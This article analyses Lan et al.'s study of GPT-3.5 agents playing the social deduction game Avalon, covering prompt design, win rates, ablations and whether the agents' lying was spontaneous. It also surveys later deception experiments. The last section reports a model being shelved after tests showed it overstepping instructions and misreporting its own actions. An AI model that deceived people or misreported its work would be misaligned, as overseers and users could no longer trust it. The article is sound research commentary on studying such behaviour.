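# LLM Agents Playing Avalon: Persuasion, Leadership and Deception in the Study by Lan et al.

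## The paper, the game of Avalon and how the agents were built

Avalon is a social deduction board game for five to ten players in which a hidden minority tries to sabotage the majority's missions. Players have secret roles, and they talk, vote and try to work out who is on which side. In *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation*, Lan, Hu and colleagues (2023) had LLM agents play every role in a six-player version of the game. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that generates text, and an LLM agent is such a model inside a program that repeatedly prompts it to observe an environment, decide and act. The agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, argued in writing about whom to trust, voted and sabotaged missions. The researchers then searched the transcripts for leadership, persuasion, cooperation and deception.

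They found all four. Agents on the evil side sometimes lied about who they were, but this is hard to interpret because Avalon rewards the evil side for lying. What we can infer about LLM agents in other settings depends a good deal on what the researchers put into the prompts, so we need to look closely at how the agents were built before turning to the results.

### Publication and aim

Yihuai Lan and Zhiqiang Hu, who contributed equally, wrote the paper with seven co-authors from universities in Guangzhou, Hong Kong and Singapore and from Tencent and Verily. They released a preprint in October 2023 and published the final version in November 2024 in the proceedings of EMNLP, a major conference on natural language processing that met in Miami. The design of the agents is essentially the same in both versions, but the number and outcomes of the main matches differ.

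Lan and colleagues argue that earlier work with LLM agents had looked mostly at honest and cooperative behaviour. One group had simulated a software company staffed by agents, and another had built a sandbox world where each agent had a social role. Misinformation and conflict are familiar problems among people online, but the researchers saw little work on the corresponding behaviour in agents.

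The gap in earlier research was narrower than this suggests. In a table comparing their work with eight earlier studies, Lan and colleagues credit one, by Xu and colleagues, with examining leadership, teamwork, confrontation and camouflage (the final version's word for an agent claiming a false identity). Xu and colleagues' agents played Werewolf, another social deduction game, and Lan and colleagues later used a version adapted to Avalon as opponents in their matches. Compared with that study, Lan and colleagues add persuasion and the sharing of clues, and their agent is more elaborate. They preferred Avalon because Werewolf eliminates players during the game, while in Avalon everyone stays in until the end.

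Avalon already had a strong artificial player in DeepRole, a program described by Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*. Playing with four humans, DeepRole won 60.0% of its games, while a human in its place won 48.1%. It did this without sending or reading chat messages. Language models were much weaker at first. In *AvalonBench*, Light, Cai and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on the good side against simple rule-based bots. It won 22.2% of its games, while a rule-based bot in the same seat won 38.2%.

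### The six-player game

Four players are good and two are evil. At the start each player learns their own role and, depending on the role, something about the others.

| Role | Side | What the player learns about the others |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin | good | which two players are evil, but not which of them is Morgana and which the Assassin |
| Percival | good | which two players are Merlin and Morgana, but not which is which |
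| Loyal Servant (two players) | good | nothing |
| Morgana | evil | who the Assassin is |
| Assassin | evil | who Morgana is |

The game runs for three to five rounds. In each round, a leader opens a discussion about who should go on a quest, a mission for two or three players. Everyone then votes on the team in public. If more than half agree, the team goes; if not, the next player becomes leader, and the discussion and vote start again. On the quest, each team member submits a card in secret. Good players can only submit a success card, while evil players may choose success or failure. One failure card makes the quest fail. The good side wins after three successful quests, and the evil side wins after three failed ones or by identifying Merlin.

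That last rule complicates the talk. Evil players need the others to vote them onto teams, so they have to pretend to be good. Merlin knows exactly whom to keep off the team but can't say so openly, because the Assassin is listening. Percival wants to follow Merlin but has two candidates for the role, which gives Morgana a reason to act like Merlin. Even a Loyal Servant may bluff, hinting at secret knowledge to draw the Assassin's attention away from the real Merlin. Good play therefore involves concealment on both sides, and sometimes outright lying.

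The version that the agents played departs from the usual rules in a few places. Under the usual rules, described in Dized's *Ending the game and assassinating Merlin*, the Assassin guesses who Merlin is only after three quests have succeeded, as the evil side's last chance to win. The rules prompt that Lan and colleagues print lets the Assassin guess at the end of any round. A correct guess wins at once, and a wrong one exposes the Assassin. But their own description of Avalon puts the guess at the end of the game, and it is not clear which rule their program enforced. If it was the one in the prompt, an Assassin who spots a careless Merlin in round one can win immediately.

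Two smaller differences help the good side. Under the usual rules, as described by Serrino and colleagues, the evil players win if five teams in a row are rejected. In Lan and colleagues' version, the leader picks the team instead. The published six-player game also includes quests for four players, while this version limits teams to three. A random team of three avoids both evil players one time in five, compared with one time in fifteen for a team of four.

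### The framework, module by module

Lan and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, without retraining it. Their framework is a chain of prompts in which the output of one prompt becomes part of the input to the next. They used the variant gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, which accepts longer inputs than the standard one, at a temperature of 0.3. Temperature sets how much chance affects the choice of each word. At 0 the model nearly always produces the most likely continuation, and 0.3 allows a little variety.

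Every agent starts with the rules of the game and a role prompt, which contains a role name with a short introduction, a goal (the winning conditions) and an initial strategy, a line or so of advice on how to play the part. Lan and colleagues give Morgana's prompt as their example. Her goal is to win by deliberately making quests fail in three rounds, alone or with her teammate. Her initial strategy begins "You always pretend to be a loyal servant" and then tells her to recommend herself for quests and let them fail. The researchers therefore explicitly asked for a false identity. The general rules, which all six agents receive, also include a warning against casually revealing one's role, except when "cheating other players".

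Light and colleagues instead instructed each agent not to forget its identity and not to pretend to be other roles, perhaps to stop the model from losing track of its part. Although their rules also advised players to keep their true identity secret, their evil agents often gave themselves away. In one transcript, the Assassin proposes a team and explains that it will bring victory closer for the forces of evil.

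Once play begins, each agent has its own memory. An entry in it records who spoke, what they said, in which round, and whether the message was public or private. What the host reveals to Merlin at the start, for instance, is private to Merlin. Transcripts soon outgrow what the model can take in, and long inputs can make its answers worse, so the framework compresses older material at every round:

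$$M_t = \langle \mathrm{SMR}(M_{t-1}),\ (R_t^{p_1}, \dots, R_t^{p_6}, I_t) \rangle$$

$M_t$ is the memory at round $t$, and $M_{t-1}$ is the memory from the round before. SMR is a prompt that has the model summarise $M_{t-1}$. $R_t^{p_1}$ to $R_t^{p_6}$ are the six players' responses in round $t$, $I_t$ is what the host has said in that round, and the angle brackets mean that the program joins the pieces into one text. Each agent keeps a separate memory, although the formula has no index to show whose it is. Since each summary takes in the previous one, a remark from round one has been summarised three times by round four. A Loyal Servant checking whether Morgana has contradicted herself may therefore no longer have her original words.

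The analysis module comes next. The model receives the memory and the agent's own role, and writes up to 100 words on the likely roles and strategies of the players who may be its enemies. This text then goes into the planning module:

$$P_t^{p_i} = \mathrm{PLAN}(M_t,\ H_t^{p_i},\ P_{t-1}^{p_i},\ RI^{p_i},\ G^{p_i},\ S^{p_i})$$

The superscript $p_i$ marks the player whose plan it is. The rest reads as follows:

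- $P_t^{p_i}$ is the plan for round $t$, and $P_{t-1}^{p_i}$ the same player's plan from the round before.
- PLAN is the planning prompt.
- $M_t$ is the memory, as in the first formula.
- $H_t^{p_i}$ is the analysis of the other players.
- $RI^{p_i}$ is the role information, meaning the role's name and introduction.
- $G^{p_i}$ is the goal and $S^{p_i}$ the strategy, which in the first game is the initial strategy.

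The prompt requires the plan to stay in harmony with the goal and the existing strategy. An agent can adapt to events, but all of Morgana's plans start from the advice to pose as a servant.

Then the model chooses an action, given everything so far and the host's latest instruction. It can choose players, vote, make a quest succeed or fail, give a non-verbal signal or stay silent. The signals include opening and closing the eyes, which is how players at a real table recognise their teammates. The choice stays hidden from the host and the other agents. They see the output of the response module, where the model turns the action into a statement of at most 100 words. Lan and colleagues remark in the early version that agents are "not bound by truthfulness" when they write this statement, but the response prompt doesn't include that permission. The prompt contains an instruction to give the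 host a detailed answer that fits the chosen action, and it repeats the role, goal, strategy and plan, so any licence to lie comes from those.

After a game, the model revises its strategy in a step called experience learning. It receives the summaries of the game and the true roles of all the players, then suggests three ways to play its role better. The suggestions have to name roles instead of player numbers so that they still apply when the seats change. A second prompt tells the model to work them into the strategy, keeping the old one's advantages and staying within two sentences. The model also describes, in up to 100 words, how the other roles played, and the agent receives these notes in later games. Morgana's instructions can therefore change over consecutive games. The advice to pretend probably survives, because the model is told to keep what was good, but its exact wording may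 have changed by the tenth game.

### One turn by Morgana

In the following example turn, the last statement comes from an example of camouflage in Lan and colleagues' paper, but the steps leading up to it are invented. Morgana is player 3, the Assassin is player 5, and the host has just asked for a discussion of the two candidates for the first quest.

1. Morgana's memory holds a private entry, that player 5 is the Assassin, and one public remark: player 1 has proposed players 1 and 2. There is hardly anything to summarise yet.
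2. In the analysis module the model writes that player 1 sounds very sure of things for a first round and could be Merlin.
3. The planning module combines this with the goal and the initial strategy. The plan is to pose as a loyal servant, get onto the team, and keep player 5 off it, so that a failed quest throws suspicion on only one of the two evil players.
4. The action is to choose players 3 and 4. Nobody else sees this step.
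5. The response module produces the public statement. It begins with the words "As a loyal servant" and puts forward players 3 and 4 for the round 1 quest.
6. The statement enters the memories of all six agents as a public message, and the next player speaks.

The false claim in step 5 is almost a copy of the initial strategy, down to the words "loyal servant". That strategy was in the model's input three times as it produced the claim, at planning, action and response.

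### What happens when an answer is unclear

The agents answer in free prose, but the game program needs a definite choice. Lan and colleagues therefore have a language model, at temperature 0, read each answer and extract player numbers for a selection, or true, false or none for a vote. "None" means that the answer expressed no obvious attitude, in which case the program counts a vote on a proposed team as agreement and a quest card as failure. If an agent names too many players for a quest, the program cuts the list to the required size. If the agent names too few, the host asks again, and after several failed attempts the program fills the team at random.

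These defaults skew the results. Counting vague votes as agreement makes leaders look more popular than they are. Counting vague quest responses as failures helps the evil side and makes its players look more aggressive. Lan and colleagues mention no exception for good players, who under the rules can only submit success. If there was none, a Loyal Servant that gave a vague answer when asked for its card could make its own side's quest fail.

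It is hard to tell how often any of this happened, because Lan and colleagues do not report how many votes or quest cards the default rules decided. In a side test of different base models, 85.0% of GPT-3.5's responses met the requirements for discussing, selecting players and voting, compared with 59.9% for Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta. Some of GPT-3.5's failures, about one response in seven, presumably came in discussion, where no default applies.

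## Matches against another agent design: win rates and removed modules

Lan and colleagues tested how well their agents play against a baseline, the adapted Werewolf agents, in two sets of 10 consecutive games. In one set, their agents played the four good roles and the baseline agents played the two evil ones. In the other, they swapped sides. All the agents used the same version of GPT-3.5 and received the same rules and role descriptions, so a difference in results should come from how each design prompts the model.

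### The baseline agents

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built the original agents for seven-player Werewolf in *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*. Two players are secretly werewolves and eliminate someone every night. The survivors argue during the day and vote on whom to throw out.

Their design also wraps prompts around an unmodified GPT-3.5. Before an agent speaks, the model receives the rules, its role and a few tips from human play, followed by the 15 latest messages. A simple matching rule adds important older messages, such as one in which a player reveals a role. The model also answers seven questions about what has happened, five from a list the researchers wrote and two of its own, and uses the answers to write a short reflection on the state of the game. Finally, it reasons step by step about what to say. The design has no separate planning step like the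 one in Lan and colleagues' framework.

The agents can also learn from earlier games. After each game, the program stores what every player said, the player's reflection at the time and a score. A winner's score is 1,000 minus the number of days the game lasted, and a loser's is the number of days, which rewards quick wins and slow defeats. In later games, the program looks up similar situations, and the model compares the worst-scoring response with some with middling scores to extract a suggestion. These suggestions can be vague, such as one that tells the agent to "vote to kill someone based on your observation and analysis".

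Xu and colleagues ran 50 games for each amount of stored experience. The villagers did better with 10 or 20 stored games, but showed no clear trend beyond that. The werewolves had no access to the stored games and were meant to be a constant baseline, but how often they disguised themselves changed as the villagers drew on more experience. Xu and colleagues warn that a model's ability in such games may shift with its opponents' ability.

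It is also unclear how well Lan and colleagues adapted the design to Avalon. Xu and colleagues found that the model came up with much the same questions for every role, so they wrote more helpful ones for each role in Werewolf. Avalon roles such as Merlin and Morgana would need new questions, but Lan and colleagues do not describe the ones they wrote. A poor adaptation would make any opponent seem stronger than it is.

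### The results, and what the quest cards explain

The framework's agents won 90% of their games on the good side and 100% on the evil side. Ten games per side is very few, but the overall difference is large enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. The good side won nine games when the framework's agents played it and none when the baseline agents did. If the two designs were equally strong, Fisher's exact test puts the chance of a gap at least this large at about 0.0001.

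Lan and colleagues use two more measures to explain the wins. The quest engagement rate is the share of rounds in which a player is on the quest team. The failure vote rate is the share of quest cards that are failure cards. For the evil side, they report:

| Evil players | Quest engagement rate | Failure vote rate |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | 40.3% | 84.0% |
| Baseline | 33.1% | 36.5% |

Lan and colleagues take both differences as signs of a more assertive evil side. The engagement rates are weak evidence for that, because randomly choosing two or three of the six players would put each player on the team 33% to 50% of the time. The failure votes are more striking, because the baseline's evil players submitted success cards almost two times in three, which helped their opponents win. A human evil player might do that once to gain trust, but rarely as a habit. By contrast, the framework's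 Morgana starts with a strategy of letting quests fail, and Lan and colleagues do not say whether the baseline agents had similar advice.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that teams form at random, good players always submit success cards, and nobody guesses who Merlin is. Against evil players who sabotage as rarely as the baseline's did, the good side would win about 78% of games if every team had three members, and 91% if every team had two. The framework's good agents could therefore have won most of their games without working out who was evil. With the framework's evil players, the evil side would win about 84% of games with teams of three and 52% with teams of two. (Correct guesses at Merlin would move all these figures in the evil side's favour.)

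### Removing one module at a time

Lan and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. The table gives the framework's win rates as percentages. The two right-hand columns come from the appendix and cover sets of ten games in which the framework played only the evil side. In the last column, neither side learned from experience.

| Version of the framework | Good, main matches | Evil, main matches | Evil, appendix, with learning | Evil, appendix, no learning |
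|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90 | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Without analysis | 60 | 60 | 50 | 80 |
| Without planning | 80 | 100 | – | 60 |
| Without action | 100 | 80 | – | 80 |
| Without strategy learning | 50 | 60 | 60 | – |

Lan and colleagues conclude that analysis and strategy learning matter most, and that planning and action are also crucial. Ten games per condition are too few to support these conclusions. The 95% Wilson interval, the range of underlying win rates that fit a result reasonably well, is about 60% to 98% for 9 wins in 10, 72% to 100% for 10 in 10, and 24% to 76% for 5 in 10. These ranges all overlap. The largest drop on the evil side, from 10 wins to 6, has a p-value of about 0.09 by Fisher's test, and the largest on the good side, from 9 to 5, has one of about 0.14. Both are above the usual threshold of 0.05, even before correcting for the eight such comparisons in the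 main matches.

Even these figures are too favorable, because they depend on every game being a separate trial. The agents carry their lessons from one game to the next, which makes a set of 10 games closer to a single run of learning than to ten independent tests. A good or bad lesson in game two, for example, can affect the following eight.

The results are also inconsistent across columns. Removing the planning module did not lower the evil side's win rate in the main matches, but lowered it by 30 percentage points in the appendix (Lan and colleagues give the figure as 20% in their text). The good side did slightly better without the action module. Without strategy learning, the evil side won 60% of games in the main matches, but it won 90% in the appendix when neither side learned. Perhaps learning mostly helps an agent keep up with an opponent who is also learning, or the difference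 may just be noise.

The evidence is strongest for the analysis module, since removing it lowered the win rate in all four columns. In total, the complete versions won 36 of 40 games and the versions without analysis won 25 of 40 (p-value about 0.008). This comparison mixes different settings, and the row was chosen after the fact for being the most consistent, but it does suggest that writing down who the enemies might be helps GPT-3.5 at this game. Lan and colleagues go further and call the analysis of adversaries paramount for the evil side. Their evidence is a one-game difference between agents that analysed only adversaries, which won 90% of their games, and agents that analysed only teammates, which won 80%.

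### Different numbers in the early version

In the preprint, Lan and colleagues reported longer matches of 20 games per side, in which the framework won 100% of its games as good and 70% as evil. In the final version, it won all 10 games as evil but lost some as good. They give no reason for the change. It could be luck, since the difference between 14 wins in 20 and 10 in 10 has a p-value of about 0.07. The preprint's evil players also sabotaged less than those in the final version, with a failure vote rate of 62.3%, compared with 26.2% for the baseline.

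The win rate in the preprint also depended heavily on when the match stopped. The evil side's rate was 100% after five games, 66.6% after 15 and 70% after 20. If these are running totals, as they appear to be, the framework won its first five games, five of the next ten and four of the last five. Lan and colleagues suggest that the baseline agents had learned from their own wins, but the baseline would have had no wins to learn from in the first five games, so its first useful lessons must have come from other games.

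Lan and colleagues replaced the main matches between the paper's two versions but left the older side experiments, including the appendix ablations, unchanged. This helps explain why the complete system wins 100%, 80% or 90% of its games as evil, depending on the table. The framework clearly beats the baseline in both versions, so the main finding is the same.

### How unclear answers could decide games

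In one appendix test, the framework's agents no longer received notes on how other roles play. Morgana was on the quest team in 18.3% of rounds and the Assassin in 8.3%, yet the two still won seven of ten games. Even if they never served together, an evil player was present in at most 26.6% of rounds. Ten games have at most 50 rounds, so evil players could have spoiled at most 13 quests, enough for four wins at three failed quests each. In at least three wins, then, either the Assassin identified Merlin or good players made their own quests fail, presumably by giving unclear quest answers, which the program counts as failures. Lan and colleagues do not report how the games ended.

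Their side test of base models gives some idea of how often answers were invalid. GPT-3.5's responses were valid 85.0% of the time on average across roles, but the rate was 89.7% for Morgana and only 81.7% for the Loyal Servants. If good players' quest answers were unclear about 18% of the time and each unclear answer counted as a failure, a team of three good players would fail about 45% of its quests. The framework's good agents could hardly have won nine games in ten that way, so their quest answers were probably clearer than their responses in general, or else the program didn't count good players' unclear answers as failures. The baseline's good agents may have answered less clearly, which would have helped the framework's evil side win.

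Lan and colleagues tried the framework on only one other model, the smallest chat version of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), and only in this same test. It did worst as a Loyal Servant, with only 51.9% of its responses valid. The researchers attribute its weaker results to poorer language comprehension and limits on input length. They did not take the trial further, so all their win rates come from GPT-3.5.

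### Avalon with human players

All the players in these matches were agents. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) later put language agents into games with people. In their agent, GRAIL, an LLM reads and writes the chat, and a probabilistic model estimates who is evil based on the teams, votes and quest results. The probabilistic model uses a small neural network that the researchers trained on over 100,000 recorded games. The LLM can adjust an estimate only by judging whether suspicion of a player should rise, fall or stay the same. GRAIL then votes for a team only if it rates every member as more likely good than evil.

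The rules were simpler than in Lan and colleagues' version, with no Merlin or other special roles, and GRAIL played only on the good side. A team of GRAIL agents played 20 games against each of four kinds of AI evil team and won 75% on average. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that reasons at length before answering, won 71%, and OpenAI's o4-mini won 40%.

Rahimirad and colleagues recruited 44 college students for the human study. In each game, three agents and one human played on the good side against two humans on the evil side. The students weren't told that AI agents were taking part, and the agents wrote in a casual student style with artificial typing delays, but some participants noticed anyway. The good side won 67% of 15 games with GRAIL agents and 27% of another 15 with o4-mini agents. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054).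 The human opponents were novices, so strong players might do much better.

The human evil players, who knew who was good, rated GRAIL's comments as more helpful to the good side than comments from human good players. But Rahimirad and colleagues report that GRAIL often fails to convey its reasoning persuasively. It wins mainly because it keeps good track of who is probably evil. The earlier program DeepRole played well without any chat.

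A high win rate in Avalon is therefore poor evidence of general social skill. The matches in Lan et al. show that one way of prompting GPT-3.5 beats another at this game, but part of the margin may come from opponents who seldom sabotaged quests when they had the chance. The win rates can't show how much of the margin, if any, came from skill at persuading or misleading the other players.

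## Leadership, persuasion and deception in the game transcripts

Lan and colleagues studied how the agents dealt with one another by counting several kinds of behaviour in the logs of two sets of 10 consecutive games. Some counts, such as the number of votes for a leader's team, need little interpretation. Others depend on what a player's statement means, and the researchers used ChatGPT to interpret these statements. To measure trust, for instance, they gave ChatGPT a player's response and had it judge whether the speaker trusted another player, distrusted them or was ambivalent.

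| Behaviour | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Leadership | the share of votes in favour of the teams a leader proposes |
| Persuasion | how often players propose themselves for a quest, and how often they then get on the team |
| Teamwork and confrontation | how often players express trust or distrust towards each of the other roles |
| Sharing | how much of their private information Merlin and Percival give away in the first round |
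| Deception | whether players reveal their role in the first round, claim a false one or keep it to themselves |

Lan and colleagues report no check of these labels by human raters, though one would have taken little work, since 20 games contain only about 120 opening statements. In *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon*, Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) found that even the best language models of the time were worse than humans at working out players' roles from their dialogue. Spotting distrust in a single statement is probably easier, but it still requires the kind of reading that these models did imperfectly. Lan and colleagues also use the name ChatGPT for both the labelling model and the agents' model, so the same model may have written the statements and then labelled them.

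The deception labels have another problem. In one printed example, a Loyal Servant begins a proposal with "As a loyal servant", and in another, Morgana begins hers with the same words. Only someone who knew the speakers' roles could tell that the first statement is honest and the second is a lie. The researchers do not say whether they gave ChatGPT the roles along with the text.

### Leadership

When the framework's agents led discussions as good players, they won more than 80% of the votes on average. Lan and colleagues take this as a sign of robust leadership.

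With six voters, 80% means nearly five votes in favour. Even if all four good players always agreed with the leader, the two evil players must have voted for the leader's teams at least 40% of the time (assuming the measure counts every vote, including the leader's). An evil player might approve a team because an ally is on it or because voting against it would look suspicious, and neither reason has much to do with how well the leader led.

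The high approval might also come from the agents' readiness to agree. Lan and colleagues conceded this in the preprint but left it out of the final version's discussion of leadership. The rule that counts unclear votes as agreement probably has less effect on the approval rate. If 15% of votes were unclear, about the rate of invalid answers in the side test of base models, an approval rate of 80% would still mean 76% approval among the clear votes.

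High approval didn't necessarily lead to wins, either. The researchers acknowledge that the baseline agents could also get high approval rates by proposing good players for the team, while winning few games. A better test of leadership would look at cases where the leader persuaded players who had first preferred a different team. In the printed example of leadership, a Loyal Servant simply says that the quest's success is its priority and proposes itself and player 6.

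### Persuasion

That example would also count towards the persuasion measure, since the Loyal Servant recommends itself. In the final version's games, Loyal Servants and Morgana often recommended themselves, while Merlin, Percival and the Assassin rarely did. Loyal Servants were also more likely to get on the team after volunteering than players in roles that easily attract suspicion. The framework's agents volunteered more than the baseline agents and succeeded more often, and Lan and colleagues conclude that the framework's agents are more persuasive.

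But a player can get on a team without changing anyone's mind. Leaders who propose themselves need only a majority of votes, and these agents approved most proposals. Some volunteers would also get on the team by chance.

A subtler flaw in the comparison with the baseline is that the two designs faced different audiences. A Loyal Servant built with the framework spoke to three other framework agents and two baseline agents, while a baseline Loyal Servant spoke to three other baseline agents and two framework agents. If framework agents are easier to win over, their Loyal Servants would succeed more often without being better at persuasion. The same problem affects the comparison of leaders.

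It is also unclear how much the content of an argument mattered. Lan and colleagues print an answer from a first-round discussion to illustrate how their program extracts player numbers from prose. The speaker recommends player 1 for having "consistently shown loyalty", although no quest has taken place yet. The speaker also recommends player 2, who "strongly implied their role as Morgana", an evil character, and argues that including both will improve the chances of success. This reasoning is so weak that it is unlikely to explain any votes the team received.

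A more direct measure would be to compare the analysis module's private notes on likely enemies before and after a speech, to see whether the speech moved suspicion from one player to another. The researchers report no such comparison.

Morgana's initial strategy includes an instruction to recommend herself for quests, so her rate of volunteering partly measures obedience. Yet the Assassin volunteered most among the evil roles in the preprint, and Morgana did so only in the final version. Perhaps the Assassin's strategy contains similar advice, which would make the order of the two a matter of chance. Experience learning could also have rewritten either role's strategy and changed how often it volunteered. Either way, this small difference didn't recur in a second set of games, so the other differences between roles should be read with some caution too.

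### Trust, distrust and giving too much away

Merlin often confronted Morgana and the Assassin, while Loyal Servants, who start with no information about the other players, tended to avoid conflict. Percival confronted both Merlin and Morgana. The baseline agents behaved similarly in every role. Lan and colleagues think the framework's agents adapt their strategies to their roles, much as human players do.

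The agents playing Merlin and Percival seem to have used what they knew, but not always well. Merlin knows who the evil players are from the start, so confronting them takes no deduction, and doing so repeatedly can help the Assassin identify him. Percival was confronting two players, one of whom was Merlin, his most valuable ally.

In both designs, Merlin and Percival also gave away too much of what they knew in the first round. This seems to have done the framework's Merlin little harm. The good side won nine of ten games in the main matches, so the baseline's Assassin can have won at most one by identifying Merlin. A more perceptive opponent might have ended several of these games early.

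Over the course of a game, Percival became more cooperative towards Merlin and less cooperative towards Morgana. Percival is not told which of the two is Merlin, so it seems to have inferred this from their behaviour. Loyal Servants also shifted towards cooperating with allies rather than enemies, although they continued to cooperate with enemies more than Percival did.

Games last between three and five rounds, so the figures for the last rounds come only from the longer games, which may differ from the others. With experience learning, the agents also carry notes from earlier games on how each role tends to play. Percival may have used these notes to recognise Morgana, which is still inference but easier than working without them.

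Lan and colleagues also compared agents with and without experience learning. Evil players such as Morgana confronted others too much without it, but confronted them less and cooperated more when they had it. Good players without it were less confrontational than evil players and treated everyone much alike. With experience learning, they confronted likely enemies more and likely teammates less.

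This is a plain improvement for the good side, but the word "teamwork" is misleading when applied to the evil side. ChatGPT labelled the attitude that a player expressed, and Morgana has good reason to express trust in players she is trying to defeat. When she becomes friendlier to a Loyal Servant after several games, she may well be deceiving more, yet this counts as cooperation in the measure. It could be the study's best evidence of agents becoming more deceptive with practice, but establishing that would require comparing her public statements with her private plans.

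### False identities

Lan et al. measure deception only in the first round of each game, classifying what players say about themselves as self-disclosure, camouflage or withholding. Good players in particular disclosed their roles very often. In the final version of the paper, Morgana used camouflage 10% of the time and the Assassin 15%. In the preprint, the figure for Morgana was 35%.

These percentages probably represent very few statements. Lan and colleagues do not give the denominator, but if it is 20 games, Morgana claimed a false identity in two games and the Assassin in three. The denominator may not be 20, because the framework played the evil side in only one of the two sets of 10 games in the main matches. But a count of games out of 10 could not give 15%. The researchers may have used additional games, or counted several statements from the same game when the players rejected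 a team and discussed the quest again.

If the sample was 20 games, the 95% Wilson interval is about 3% to 30% for Morgana and 5% to 36% for the Assassin. The preprint's 35% would be seven games in 20, and the difference between seven and two games has a p-value of about 0.13 by Fisher's exact test, so the drop between versions could be chance. With intervals this wide, we know little about how often these agents lied about their identity, beyond that they sometimes did.

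The measure also leaves out most of the ways to deceive in Avalon. If Morgana recommends herself for a quest, promises to help it succeed and never mentions a role, this counts as withholding, although the promise is a lie. Evil players also have the least to cover up in the first round. After a failed quest, somebody on the team has to explain it, and an evil player may deny sabotaging it or accuse an innocent teammate, but the measure doesn't count these deceptions.

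On the other hand, camouflage is not always hostile, since good players such as Merlin also have reasons to hide their roles.

### Was the deception spontaneous?

Lan and colleagues make the stronger claim that the agents behind these figures adopted deceptive behaviour spontaneously. They write that Morgana and the Assassin hid or changed their identities "without explicit instructions to do so in the initial strategy".

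For Morgana, the claim conflicts with her prompt, printed earlier in the paper, which tells her always to pretend to be a loyal servant. Hiding one's role wasn't spontaneous either, since the general rules told all six players not to reveal theirs casually. Given Morgana's instruction, a camouflage rate of 10% is surprisingly low. She may have followed it more loosely, by talking like a good player without naming a role, in which case the 10% mainly measures how often she made the pretence explicit.

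Lan and colleagues compare the camouflage with a tactic human players use to exploit Percival's uncertainty about who Merlin is. If Morgana claimed to be Merlin, she went against her instructions, which were to pose as a servant. The model would have had to work out from the rules what Percival knows and how to exploit it, or else draw on advice about Avalon in its training data. The training data probably included such advice, since posing as Merlin is a standard way to play Morgana.

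However, the researchers do not report how many of the false claims were about being Merlin, and the one example they print is a claim to be a loyal servant. Morgana used camouflage perhaps twice in all, so the reply may be supported by only one statement or none.

The Assassin is better evidence that the agents deceived spontaneously. It lied about its identity at least as often as Morgana, who had been instructed to pretend. Lan and colleagues do not print the Assassin's initial strategy, so their description of it may be correct. If the strategy contains nothing about pretending, this would suggest that the role and the goal are enough to produce the lying.

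Because of experience learning, only the first game of each set used the initial strategy unchanged. By the seventh game, the Assassin could have been following explicit advice to pose as a servant, which the model itself had written after six games. This would be interesting in its own right, as a case of a model finding that deception works and advising its use in later games. But the model would have learned the deception from the outcomes of earlier games, and we would need to see the rewritten strategies to know whether this happened.

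Lan and colleagues also argue that teamwork and confrontation are spontaneous because both appear without experience learning, but this doesn't follow. Agents without experience learning are still given their role, goal and initial strategy in the prompt. They also keep that initial strategy for every game, so they follow the researchers' advice more closely than the agents that learn.

Behaviour is usually called emergent when nobody specified it. Morgana's posing as a servant isn't emergent by that standard, because the strategy she was given includes a sentence about pretending. The model did fill in a good deal that the prompt left open, such as which players to name, when to make a false claim explicit and how to phrase it. Percival's growing trust in Merlin may also qualify as emergent, since the prompt can't have told him which player was Merlin. Removing the sentence about pretending,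 turning off experience learning and counting Morgana's false claims again would show how much more of her deception is emergent. Her goal of making quests fail would still give her a reason to lie, but the model would have to arrive at lying without being told to pretend.

The agents went against the prompt most clearly by being honest. The rules told them to be careful about revealing their roles, but the good players repeatedly revealed theirs at the start of the game. Lan and colleagues list this excessive self-disclosure among their system's limitations. It may reflect a tendency of GPT-3.5 to be open about its instructions. A more mundane explanation is that every prompt repeated the agent's role and the model copied it into its answer.

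## What later experiments show about deception by LLM agents

The main worry about deception by LLM agents is that they might mislead their users, developers or other agents without being asked to. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it could overstep its instructions and misreport its own actions, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

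This worry is about propensity, meaning what a model tends to do without being asked. Games like Avalon mostly measure capability, meaning what a model can do when asked. They assign some players a deceptive role, one whose instructions or winning conditions call for misleading the others. Most of the later experiments do the same with newer models, and only a few leave out the deceptive role.

### Skill in an assigned role

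In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) ran 188 games of Avalon with agents built on GPT-5.1, a far stronger model than the GPT-3.5 that Lan and colleagues used. Among other things, Ellawela looked for a patient strategy, in which an evil player lets early missions succeed, earns the others' trust and then sabotages a later mission.

In a set of 18 five-player games, Ellawela varied the model's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long it deliberates before answering. On average it took 7.5 seconds per decision at the low setting and 107 seconds at the high one. Evil players used the patient strategy in nine of the 12 games at medium or high effort and in none of the six at low effort. For a larger comparison, Ellawela gives a figure of 27 in 76 for five-player games at low effort. (Ellawela presents these 76 as coming from the other sets of games, but those sets contain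 only 70 games of this kind, so the six low-effort games are probably among them.)

The difference between 9 in 12 and 27 in 76 has a p-value of about 0.01 by Fisher's test. But the agents in most of these games remembered earlier ones, so an agent that found the strategy once could repeat it. The strategy was also no more common at high effort (four of six games) than at medium (five of six), and Ellawela doesn't report whether it won more games. Letting a mission succeed doesn't always help the evil side. The baseline's evil players often did so against Lan and colleagues' agents, and they nearly always lost.

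Before each speech, Ellawela reminded evil players to "deceive and create confusion while appearing trustworthy". For missions, Ellawela told them only to choose success or failure strategically, so the model decided when to sabotage.

It is harder to measure whether models deceive better than people do. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) tried to in *Hidden in Plain Text*, using Mafia, which is essentially the same game as Werewolf. They had GPT-4o agents play 35 games, each with two mafia members among ten players, and took transcripts of 28 human games from an earlier dataset. GPT-4-Turbo then read the transcripts, without the roles, and guessed which two players were the mafia. It got at least one right for 52% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 59% of the human ones. Random guessing would score 38% and 40%, respectively. Kao and colleagues conclude that LLMs are better than people at this kind of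 deception.

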